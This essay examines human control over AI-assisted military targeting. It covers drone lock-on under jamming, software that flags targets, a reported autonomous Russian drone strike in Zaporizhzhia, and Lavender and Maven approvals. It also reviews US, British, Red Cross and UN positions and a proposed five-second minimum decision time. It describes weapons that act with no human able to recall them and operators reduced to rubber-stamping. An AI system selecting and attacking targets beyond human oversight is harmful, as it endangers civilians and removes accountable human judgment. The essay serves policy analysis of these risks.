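At 500 metres, a pilot who needs 8 seconds can stop the attack in time only if the jammer has the shorter reach and the child appears almost immediately. After that, the drone flies on another six to nine seconds with nobody able to stop it. TAF advertises this as a strength, saying the software guides the drone to its target "Alone. Without you." when communication fails. The company says the module can also abort a mission mid-flight, but a pilot's order to abort would presumably need the same link. *Russia‑Ukraine war is accelerating the dangerous race toward fully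 autonomous drones* (McAuliffe, 2026) gives the example of a drone that completed an attack on a tank in November 2025 after losing its link.

Pilots are therefore least able to stop an attack where lock-on is most useful. Jamming also shortens the time for choosing the target. If a pilot can first make out a truck at 500 metres and the link fails at 300, the pilot has 6 seconds to identify it, lock on and reconsider. Pilots who see an on-screen warning that the signal is fading probably lock on sooner. They can slow down or circle first, but this uses battery power and makes the drone more likely to be shot down.

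Locking on from further away gives the pilot longer to change their mind. CSIS reports that recognition ranges have grown from 300 metres to an average of 1 kilometre in combat and up to 2 kilometres in ideal conditions. But the target looks much smaller on the screen at that distance, and the pilot often has to identify it through a cheap analogue camera. The manufacturer who called the technology raw said that FPV cameras could not recognise targets even at 500 metres. That conflicts with TAF's claim, unless its module uses a better camera or can follow an object without recognising it. Either way, a pilot may have to choose between locking on early with a poor picture and locking on late with almost no time to change their mind.

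There is a good argument that lock-on leaves the pilot with more control than many older weapons do. Few weapons let the operator change their mind after firing. Gunners cannot recall an artillery shell and may never see what it hits, whereas a pilot who locks on at 500 metres has seen the target within 15 seconds of impact. Without lock-on, a jammed drone may crash, and the pilot does not control that either. But the pilot exercises control almost entirely by selecting the target, and has little chance to correct a wrong selection.

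Fibre-optic drones also overcome jamming, and they keep the operator in control until the end of the attack. Like the Spike-ER, they send video and commands through a cable, which radio jamming cannot affect. The Institute for the Study of War reports that both sides turned to them while lock-on software was still unreliable. However, enemy troops can follow the cable back to the operators. Armed forces facing jammers can therefore choose whether to keep a person able to stop the attack, though doing so may endanger that person.

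### When the software finds the target first

With The Fourth Law's module, the square appears after the pilot has found the truck. CSIS reports that software from another Ukrainian company, ZIR System, detects possible targets automatically, locks on from a kilometre away, and can identify infantry, civilian cars, minivans, trucks, artillery and tanks. Under current Ukrainian practice a person still decides whether to attack, but that person may be accepting or rejecting a target that the software detected first.

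CSIS argues that having software draw boxes around possible targets relieves tired and stressed soldiers and lets them concentrate on harder decisions. The boxes may also help them spot a camouflaged vehicle they would have missed. But soldiers are likely to notice less outside the boxes, such as a launcher the software failed to detect or people waiting at a bus stop beside the target. In a study by Parasuraman and colleagues, participants noticed far fewer movements on the map when a flashing bar drew their attention elsewhere, and a box around a truck could have a similar effect.

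The label in the box also gives the pilot limited information. Bondar told the Kyiv Independent that the software can distinguish a tank from a person, but that nobody has solved the problem of telling a Russian soldier from a Ukrainian one, or a soldier from a civilian. Even when the software correctly labels a car, the pilot may still have to find out who is driving it.

How much a pilot should trust the boxes also depends on where the drone is. If software flags 95 per cent of military trucks and mistakenly flags 5 per cent of civilian ones, then on a road near the front with 10 trucks of each kind, about one flagged truck in twenty is civilian. On a road near a town with 10 military trucks and 190 civilian ones, about half the flagged trucks are civilian. The software has the same error rates on both roads, but a pilot who learned to trust it on the first would make many mistakes on the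 second.

Automation can also put much more than 15 seconds between selecting a target and attacking it. The Kyiv Independent watched a test in which a reconnaissance drone photographed a car from every angle and passed the pictures to a cheap attack drone, which had to find the car by itself. Rain blurred the attack drone's camera, and the drone flew off course for about 20 minutes before finding its way. The operators chose not to touch the controls, which was reasonable on a training field. In war, such a drone might fly 100 kilometres, which would take 50 minutes at 120 kilometres an hour, and the car's owner could pick up his children in that time.

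Operators can still control drones at long range, however. Ukraine's long-range Lyutyi drone flies parts of its route by itself, but CSIS reports that operators still fly most final approaches by hand, in one case to a target more than 1,250 kilometres away. One operator said he usually receives a target analysis and mission plan of 15 to 20 pages from people he does not know. His role is mainly to strike targets that others have carefully selected, which is almost the opposite of an FPV pilot's role.

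### Weapons that select for themselves

Both sides have reportedly tested drones that need no pilot to mark the target. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) describes a claim by Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone developer, about ten drones used near the town of Chasiv Yar in about mid-2024. He said they cut their links, searched for Russian soldiers and killed some without any person making the final decision. Ukraine has not confirmed the claim. The article notes that such attacks may leave no operator's log or video, which makes them hard to verify and easy to deny.

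In May 2025 a Ukrainian specialist described a group of six Russian drones whose wings were different colours, apparently so that the drones could recognise one another. The Institute for the Study of War said that drones of this type reportedly find, classify and select targets without an operator's authorisation, and that Russia was launching 30 to 50 of them a day.

The most closely examined case is the Russian strike in Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026. According to The New York Times, software aimed the drone at part of a petrol station, probably the propane tanks. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine* reports that the drone failed to clear an apartment building on the way, hit a wall and exploded near people sheltering below. Neither the operators nor, as far as anyone can tell, the software had chosen the place where the three victims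 died.

Ukrainian investigators examined this drone and other Russian Molniya drones. The evidence that software was choosing the aim point varies in strength.

| Evidence | Where it comes from | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A camera but no control antenna | Wreckage of Molniya drones | The drone could have followed a preset route |
| No radio signals from a group of about six drones | Ukrainian air defence officials | The same |
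| Nvidia minicomputers | Reporters photographed them in two largely intact drones, and Nvidia identified them | Whether the drone that killed people carried one |
| Stored pictures of the terrain | Ukrainian experts who read an unencrypted module | These help a drone to navigate, not to select a target |
| Code listing the kinds of object to attack | The same experts | Whether the software had chosen anything before the crash |

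The code is by far the strongest evidence that the drone chose its own target. Rzeczpospolita's *Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary* notes that a missing antenna would not by itself prove it. The Molfar Intelligence Institute, a Ukrainian research group, points out that the US Tomahawk missile was already navigating by matching images of the ground in the 1980s, so the terrain pictures would not prove it either. Only the code suggests that the software had learned to look for propane tanks, and the published accounts rely on what Ukrainian experts said the code contained.

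Reports of the investigation also disagree about where the computers were found. Tom's Hardware writes that investigators recovered modules from this attack and from intact test drones. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) says they were in the wreckage of other drones. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) reports that, according to Ukrainian officials, the module in the drone that struck Zaporizhzhia was unencrypted, but notes that the newspaper's article does not show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people.

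Not every Molniya had the same equipment. Shortly before the strike, Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to Ukraine's defence minister, reported one with only a camera and a computer and no control antenna. Mediafax's *Dezvăluire. Rușii folosesc drone complet autonome, invizibile pentru detectoare și interferențele electromagnetice* identifies that computer as a different make, a FlyCore board. The drone of 6 July was probably choosing its own aim point, since it flew silently in a group during a series of similar attacks. But this is an inference from related drones and from the experts' reading of the code, and nobody has published a record of what this drone's software was doing when it hit the wall.

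Even if the inference is right, people disagree about how much the machine decided. Colonel Serhiy Minaiev, who commands the city's air defences, said machines were deciding to strike. Vadym Kushnikov, a drone specialist in Kharkiv, called the drone a preprogrammed tool trained to track particular objects. McAuliffe considers its targeting less fully autonomous than that of the V2U, another Russian drone. All three descriptions fit a drone whose software selected a tank after its operators had chosen a petrol station.

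The missing antenna may have mattered more to the people on the ground than the choice of tank. Rzeczpospolita puts Zaporizhzhia about 10 to 20 kilometres from the front, so a drone flying at 120 kilometres an hour would need at least five to ten minutes to arrive. Without a link, nobody could have called it back during that time. A pilot with a live picture might have flown over the building or seen people sheltering below it. But whoever sent the drone had already decided to attack a petrol station in a city, and might not have turned back.

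According to Tom's Hardware, the city has since put up about 240 miles of anti-drone netting, as well as plastic sheeting at odd angles around propane tanks to confuse image recognition. The sheeting may protect the tanks, but a drone that fails to recognise them could look for the next target on its list, and no operator would be watching to see which one.

Investigators could read this code only because it was not encrypted. CSIS reports that Ukrainian developers already encrypt their software so that Russia cannot copy it. If Russia does the same, investigators who recover an intact drone may learn little more than that it has a camera and a computer but no antenna.

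## What laws, policies and proposals require of the operator

The law of war requires checks before an attack, but no treaty sets a minimum time for deciding on one. Additional Protocol I of 1977, which supplements the Geneva Conventions, requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is military. If in doubt about whether a person is a civilian, they must presume that he is. They must also call off an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military. The United States and Israel have not ratified the protocol, but both accept that they must distinguish civilians from fighters and take feasible precautions.

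Lawyers usually take "feasible" to mean practicable in the circumstances, including military ones, so a Patriot crew with one minute has to check less than staff preparing a strike on a fixed site months ahead. Automation could therefore justify demanding more of operators, because when software saves analysts an hour, a check they previously had no time for becomes feasible. But a commander who has already used that hour to attack more targets can argue that nobody had time for the check. It would be odd to excuse a shortage of time that the commander created, but the word "feasible" does not clearly rule out that excuse.

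### Meaningful human control

Campaigners wanted a more explicit standard. In April 2013 the British group Article 36 published *Killer Robots: UK Government Policy on Fully Autonomous Weapons*, which called for "meaningful human control" over individual attacks. The phrase spread quickly, probably in part because governments could support it without agreeing on what it meant. Article 36 later explained that a person who presses a fire button because a computer prompts them to, without understanding the situation, does not have control in any substantial sense.

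Under the strictest reading, the operator must have control at the moment of attack. In 2014 the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group made up mostly of academics, told governments that a commander or operator needs full awareness of the target area, enough time to deliberate about the target and the likely side effects, and a way to abort the attack quickly. These conditions closely match the three measures used here: time, information and the power to stop.

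Horowitz and Scharre objected in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems* (2015) that a standard cannot show what is new about autonomy if many accepted weapons fail it. Ordinary artillery, for example, would fail the strict reading. Supporters of that reading can answer that a shell at least goes roughly where the gunner aimed it, whereas a weapon that searches for targets may attack something nobody had in mind. That seems right, but it supports limiting where and how long a weapon may search, which a force can do without having an operator watch the attack.

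Ekelhof reads the phrase more broadly. In *Moving Beyond Semantics on Autonomous Weapons* (2019), she describes how a pilot may release a guided bomb on coordinates that other people have chosen, without seeing the target. Any control in such a case lies in the planning, the rules of engagement and the command structure as well as in the cockpit. This is a much better description of how armed forces work, so a rule that covers only the person who releases the weapon would miss most of the decisions.

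The weakness of shared control is that people plan every attack, so a commander can always claim that someone exercised control at some point. Many people had a part in the strike on the school in Minab, and apparently none of them compared the old database entry with a recent picture. Shared control means little unless a force can identify who checked the target, what they checked it against, and how long before the attack they did so.

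*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) gives the most developed philosophical account of meaningful human control. It sets two conditions, called tracking and tracing. Tracking requires the whole system, people and machines together, to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the facts that matter to those reasons. Tracing requires that the outcome can be traced back to at least one person who understands what the system can do and accepts responsibility for its effects.

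Suppose a commander wants to destroy a rocket launcher, but not with children on board. A weapon that follows the launcher perfectly but hits it after children have climbed on fails the tracking condition. A weapon that breaks off when people approach would better meet the condition, even with no operator watching. The account therefore allows that automation can increase human control, which the strict reading hardly does.

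The use of Lavender, as the officers described it, met the tracing condition but not the tracking condition. Commanders reportedly accepted the software's known error rate, so one can trace responsibility to them, if not to the officers who confirmed the names. But the software could not take into account that a militant had given his phone to his son, which should have mattered to anyone who wanted to attack militants.

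Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's account is more useful to designers and investigators than to an operator with 45 seconds to decide. It also does not specify whose reasons count when a commander, a lawyer and a programmer disagree, or how responsive a system has to be to those reasons.

### American, British and Red Cross positions

US Directive 3000.09 requires that autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". US policy avoids the phrase "meaningful human control" and does not require operators to be in constant control. Just Security notes that the "appropriate levels" standard has no agreed definition, and that the United States told the UN in 2016 that the vagueness was deliberate, because the right level depends on the weapon and its surroundings.

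The directive is more specific about design. Trained operators must be able to understand the controls and switch functions on and off. If an uncrewed semi-autonomous system loses its communications link, it must not attack targets that an operator had not already selected. A drone that kept flying towards a truck its operator had already selected would comply, even though nobody could call it back.

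The protection this gives depends on what counts as a target the operator has selected. The directive lets a semi-autonomous weapon attack a "specific target group", such as a particular formation of tanks. Just Security gives the example of a brigade that sends a swarm of drones against a formation that reconnaissance found 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover. It is unclear whether the swarm may hunt for them one by one, or who would be responsible if it hit the wrong vehicles. If the original order still covers each tank, the operator can count as having selected targets that no person has individually identified.

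The directive also focuses on weapons, while much of the current dispute is about software used before anyone has chosen a weapon. Just Security finds it unclear how the directive would apply to AI agents that propose or carry out plans. A force could comply fully with the directive and still let an officer accept targets from a list without looking at the evidence.

In mid-2026 the White House ordered the Pentagon to review and update the directive within 90 days. The Pentagon's targeting doctrine, revised in April, may indicate how the directive will change. According to NDTV, the doctrine says AI is expected to shorten the time from detection to firing and "increase the tempo of operations", and it suggests that the speed of future war may require completely autonomous systems. This is fairly direct evidence of how US planners want to use the time saved, though it comes from a chapter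 about the future. The doctrine also acknowledges "serious moral and legal dilemmas" and a need for clear ethical guidelines, but it does not provide them.

In February 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic fell out over restrictions the company wanted to keep on the use of its Claude models, including their use in fully autonomous weapons. By about 1 October, a US appeals court had upheld the Pentagon's blacklisting of the company, according to C4ISRNET (2026).

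The British Ministry of Defence's policy paper *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022) requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. That can mean supervising the weapon live or setting the limits within which it operates. In the second case, a person could draw a box on a map, list the kinds of vehicle to attack, and leave the choice of individual vehicles to the weapon. The policy is therefore closer to Ekelhof's reading than to the strict one, and it could permit most of what critics mean by letting machines choose targets. Its general principles apply to all military AI, including decision support, but the sentence about human involvement concerns weapons.

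The International Committee of the Red Cross proposes the strictest rules. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that it wants a ban on autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot predict and on those that target people directly. For other autonomous weapons, its 2021 position recommends limits on the kinds of target, the area, the duration and the presence of civilians, along with enough supervision for a person to intervene in time. These limits would settle some of the operator's decisions in advance. Much less can go wrong with a weapon that may attack only radar sets for ten minutes in an area without civilians than with one that may search a town for trucks. In separate papers on decision-support systems, the Red Cross urges armed forces to use them to support human judgment rather than replace it.

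| | Human role | Covers decision-support systems? | Minimum time |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Directive 3000.09 | "Appropriate levels of human judgment" | Not clearly | None |
| British policy | "Context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons | In its general principles only | None |
| Red Cross position on autonomous weapons | Supervision and timely intervention, within strict limits on use | No, separate papers do | None |

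Not specifying a time is defensible, since a fixed site and an incoming missile call for very different amounts of it. But none of the three would settle whether B.'s 20-second check was adequate.

### The UN text of September 2026

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with protocols on mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. In 2023 they asked a group of government experts to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument" without deciding in advance whether the instrument would be binding, according to the group's chair in a UN transcript.

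*CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (2025), the expert group's working draft, largely repeats existing law. For example, it prohibits attacking civilians with autonomous weapons, which is already illegal with any weapon. It also contains a clause on "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Early in 2026, the chair moved this clause from the part about existing law to the part about obligations specific to autonomous weapons, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report*, which covers the talks for disarmament campaigners. The move would support the argument that states were accepting a new duty.

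The chair also put "identify" back beside "select and engage" in the description of the weapons. Some delegations worried that this would narrow the text's scope. If a weapon must do all three to be covered, a government could argue that its weapon falls outside the text because a person identified the type of target beforehand. The chair added a paragraph to address this concern.

The group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September. The Dutch foreign minister, whose country chaired the talks, announced that 128 states had agreed, according to The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). Under the consensus rule, this means that no state blocked the text, though some may not have fully supported it.

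IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026) relays a Washington Post report that the United States and Russia forced the removal of several safeguards, including a requirement for people to review targets selected by AI. Nothing else reported about the UN talks came as close to a rule about what an operator must do. The requirement would still have needed a definition of "review", because an officer who clicks "accept" after two seconds could claim to have reviewed the target.

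According to Politis' *Όπλα AI χωρίς «φρένο»*, Human Rights Watch, which followed the negotiations, found that the final text also no longer mentioned predictability, reliability, explainability or traceability. Operators need the first three to know when to doubt a machine, and investigators need traceability to find out what happened. The text still recognises that complying with the law of war requires human judgement and control.

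States already disagree about what that sentence commits them to. In another UN transcript, Turkey said that the references to control and judgement create no legal standard beyond existing law and do not require "constant direct human control" of a weapon in every phase of its use. A government that supports a treaty could read the same sentence as the start of a new rule.

### The review conference of November 2026

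The convention's members met in Geneva from 16 to 20 November to decide what to do with the text. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed opening negotiations on a set of rules, according to CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*. As the meeting began, Le Poidevin (2026) reported in *US and Russia to oppose talks on limiting autonomous weapons* that the US and Russia looked set to resist binding rules. Both countries maintain that existing law is sufficient.

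The talks ran past four in the morning on 21 November. Russia's objections to the rules of procedure had forced the cancellation of some formal sessions, and diplomats spent hours of the last night on a few words. About 100 countries favour binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel are among those opposed, according to a Reuters report carried by Business Standard, *Nations agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028*. Ukraine, which uses drones that track their own targets in its war, was among the states that supported or would accept a protocol, according to the Ukrainian news site LB.ua.

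The conference gave the experts two more years to "elaborate" an instrument and to recommend whether it should be binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a significant achievement and said that a binding treaty was still possible. The Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity. A diplomat from a country that wants new law told Reuters that the result was disappointing "but could have been much worse". That is probably the fairest assessment, since the talks survived and nobody gave up a position.

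Counts of supporters vary because they measure different things. In August, Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition of campaign groups, counted just over 70 states ready to negotiate on the basis of the experts' text. The figure of about 100 refers to support for binding rules. In October, 163 states backed a resolution in a UN General Assembly committee that, according to the Red Cross, called for negotiating an instrument. A single objection is enough to block a decision in Geneva, so none of these majorities could prevail there.

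Some observers want to move the negotiations elsewhere, as governments did for the treaties banning anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. This could produce a stronger treaty, but the United States and Russia joined neither of the earlier ones and would very likely stay out of this one too. It would then not bind some of the states whose operators matter most here.

Even a strong treaty on autonomous weapons would leave out much of what critics of automated targeting object to, because people approve the attacks that Lavender and Maven help to prepare. A state could sign such a treaty and still let its officers approve whatever targets the system shows them.

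### When an approval button is not enough

Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, reports that witnesses made this criticism to the US Congress on 16 September 2026, saying that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over decisions made with AI. Article 36 had made much the same point about the fire button years earlier. The testimony is a warning, not a measurement, but it is consistent with the case of the artillery officer who kept clicking "accept" without knowing why the software had flagged his targets.

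Turning the warning into a rule is harder. The most concrete attempt comes from Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), which wants Congress to require at least five seconds for a human to decide before any autonomous lethal engagement. Commanders could waive the rule when a mission required it, if Congress was notified, and defensive systems that must act without delay would be exempt. ARI sees the minimum as shifting the burden of proof, so that a force would have to justify removing people from a decision rather than keeping them in it.

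ARI bases the number on research into how quickly people grasp a situation. It estimates that a basic grasp takes at least roughly three seconds, with worthwhile gains up to about seven. *How Much Time Do Drivers Need to Obtain Situation Awareness?* (Lu, Coster and de Winter, 2017), one of its two sources, is a laboratory study of driving. Participants watched short animated clips of traffic and then reconstructed where the other cars had been. Their accuracy levelled off with clips of 7 to 12 seconds, but their estimates of the cars' relative speeds were still improving at 20 seconds.

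Five seconds is therefore short even for the study's task, which is much easier than an operator's. The participants had to remember where the cars were, while an operator has to work out who is in them, whether it is lawful to kill those people, and whether the label on the screen is wrong. ARI also writes that with 10 seconds or less, the distinction between automatic and manual operation becomes meaningless because an operator cannot process a recommendation and override it. By that reasoning, its own five-second minimum is too short, though ARI does call it a conservative floor and no guarantee of proper oversight.

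The earlier examples lead to a similar conclusion. One operator needed 30 seconds to stop an attack, and even a drone pilot who was already watching would use up the whole five-second window before the command was transmitted.

What the weapon does after the five seconds matters more than the length of the delay. If it waits for consent, the operator can take longer, and the minimum only prevents hasty approvals. If it attacks unless someone objects, the operator has five seconds to veto the attack, far less than the 30 seconds in Cummings and Mitchell's simulation. ARI says it wants semi-autonomous operation to be the norm, which suggests that the weapon would wait for consent. A statute would have to make this explicit, because a delay alone does not require a human to approve the attack.

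It would also have to deal with several targets at once. If 20 drones each propose a target at the same moment and the windows run simultaneously, one operator has a quarter of a second per target. If the windows run one after another, the last drone waits 100 seconds.

### Whether delay costs lives

The military objection to a compulsory pause is that people die while an operator deliberates. This objection is strongest in defence. If a missile flying at 300 metres a second appears 15 kilometres from a ship, the crew has 50 seconds to respond, and a five-second wait could leave no time for a second shot if the first interceptor misses. With eight missiles, an operator who spent five seconds on each in turn would use 40 of the 50 seconds. A compulsory pause here would protect only the crew of a misidentified friendly or civilian aircraft, and ARI sensibly exempts such systems.

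However, the proposal's exemption for time-critical defences covers the cases that ARI relies on most. ARI's main examples of people reduced to witnesses are the two occasions in 2003 when Patriot batteries, which are such a defence, shot down friendly aircraft. The second incident also illustrates a problem that more time would not solve. After the loss of the Tornado, the Army had put launchers on standby so that a person would have to take a deliberate step before firing. An officer then ordered them to ready status, intending only to prepare, and the system engaged automatically. The officer took the required step but either did not know or did not remember what it would do.

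Jamming can also make the rule hard to follow by cutting the operator's link to the weapon. ARI considers weapons that must work without a link both the strongest case for autonomy and the most dangerous, because nobody can recall them. The drone pilot in the earlier example has six seconds between making out a truck and losing the signal, so a compulsory five seconds would leave one second for everything else. The rule would probably not apply to pilots who choose the target themselves. If a drone searches for targets beyond the reach of its link, the force could comply only by relying on a waiver or getting the operator's consent earlier.

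A five-second delay makes little difference in most other attacks. ARI quotes Scharre's argument that a person can often authorise targets without much delay, because software still does the flying and aiming. If a mortar crew is firing on friendly troops every ten seconds, a five-second pause lets it fire at most one more round, while a ten-minute review would let it fire 60. The military case against this proposal is therefore weak, but the case against any minimum long enough for a person to investigate a doubtful target is much stronger. A single minimum can't suit both the mortar crew and a school that has been on a target list for years.

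The rule would also not affect the best-documented hurried approvals. The reported time per target was four times the proposed minimum with Lavender and nine times with Maven, and the attacks were not autonomous in either case. The rule would affect future weapons, and could usefully stop a manufacturer from selling a swarm that strikes within a second of detecting something, but it would not make the people in existing targeting rooms any more careful.

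ARI's second proposal may do more for operators. Before the Pentagon buys an AI system, the supplier would have to document the data used to build it, the conditions in which it was tested, its known failures, and the uses for which it is unsuitable. According to ARI, Maven's image recognition was first trained only on images from the Middle East and was of little use for tracking refugees in Ukraine until the developers added images from there. An operator who had read that in advance would have known when to distrust the system. The Patriot crew needed the same kind of warning about how their software classified anti-radiation missiles. The documentation would help only if it reached operators and they had the authority to act on it.
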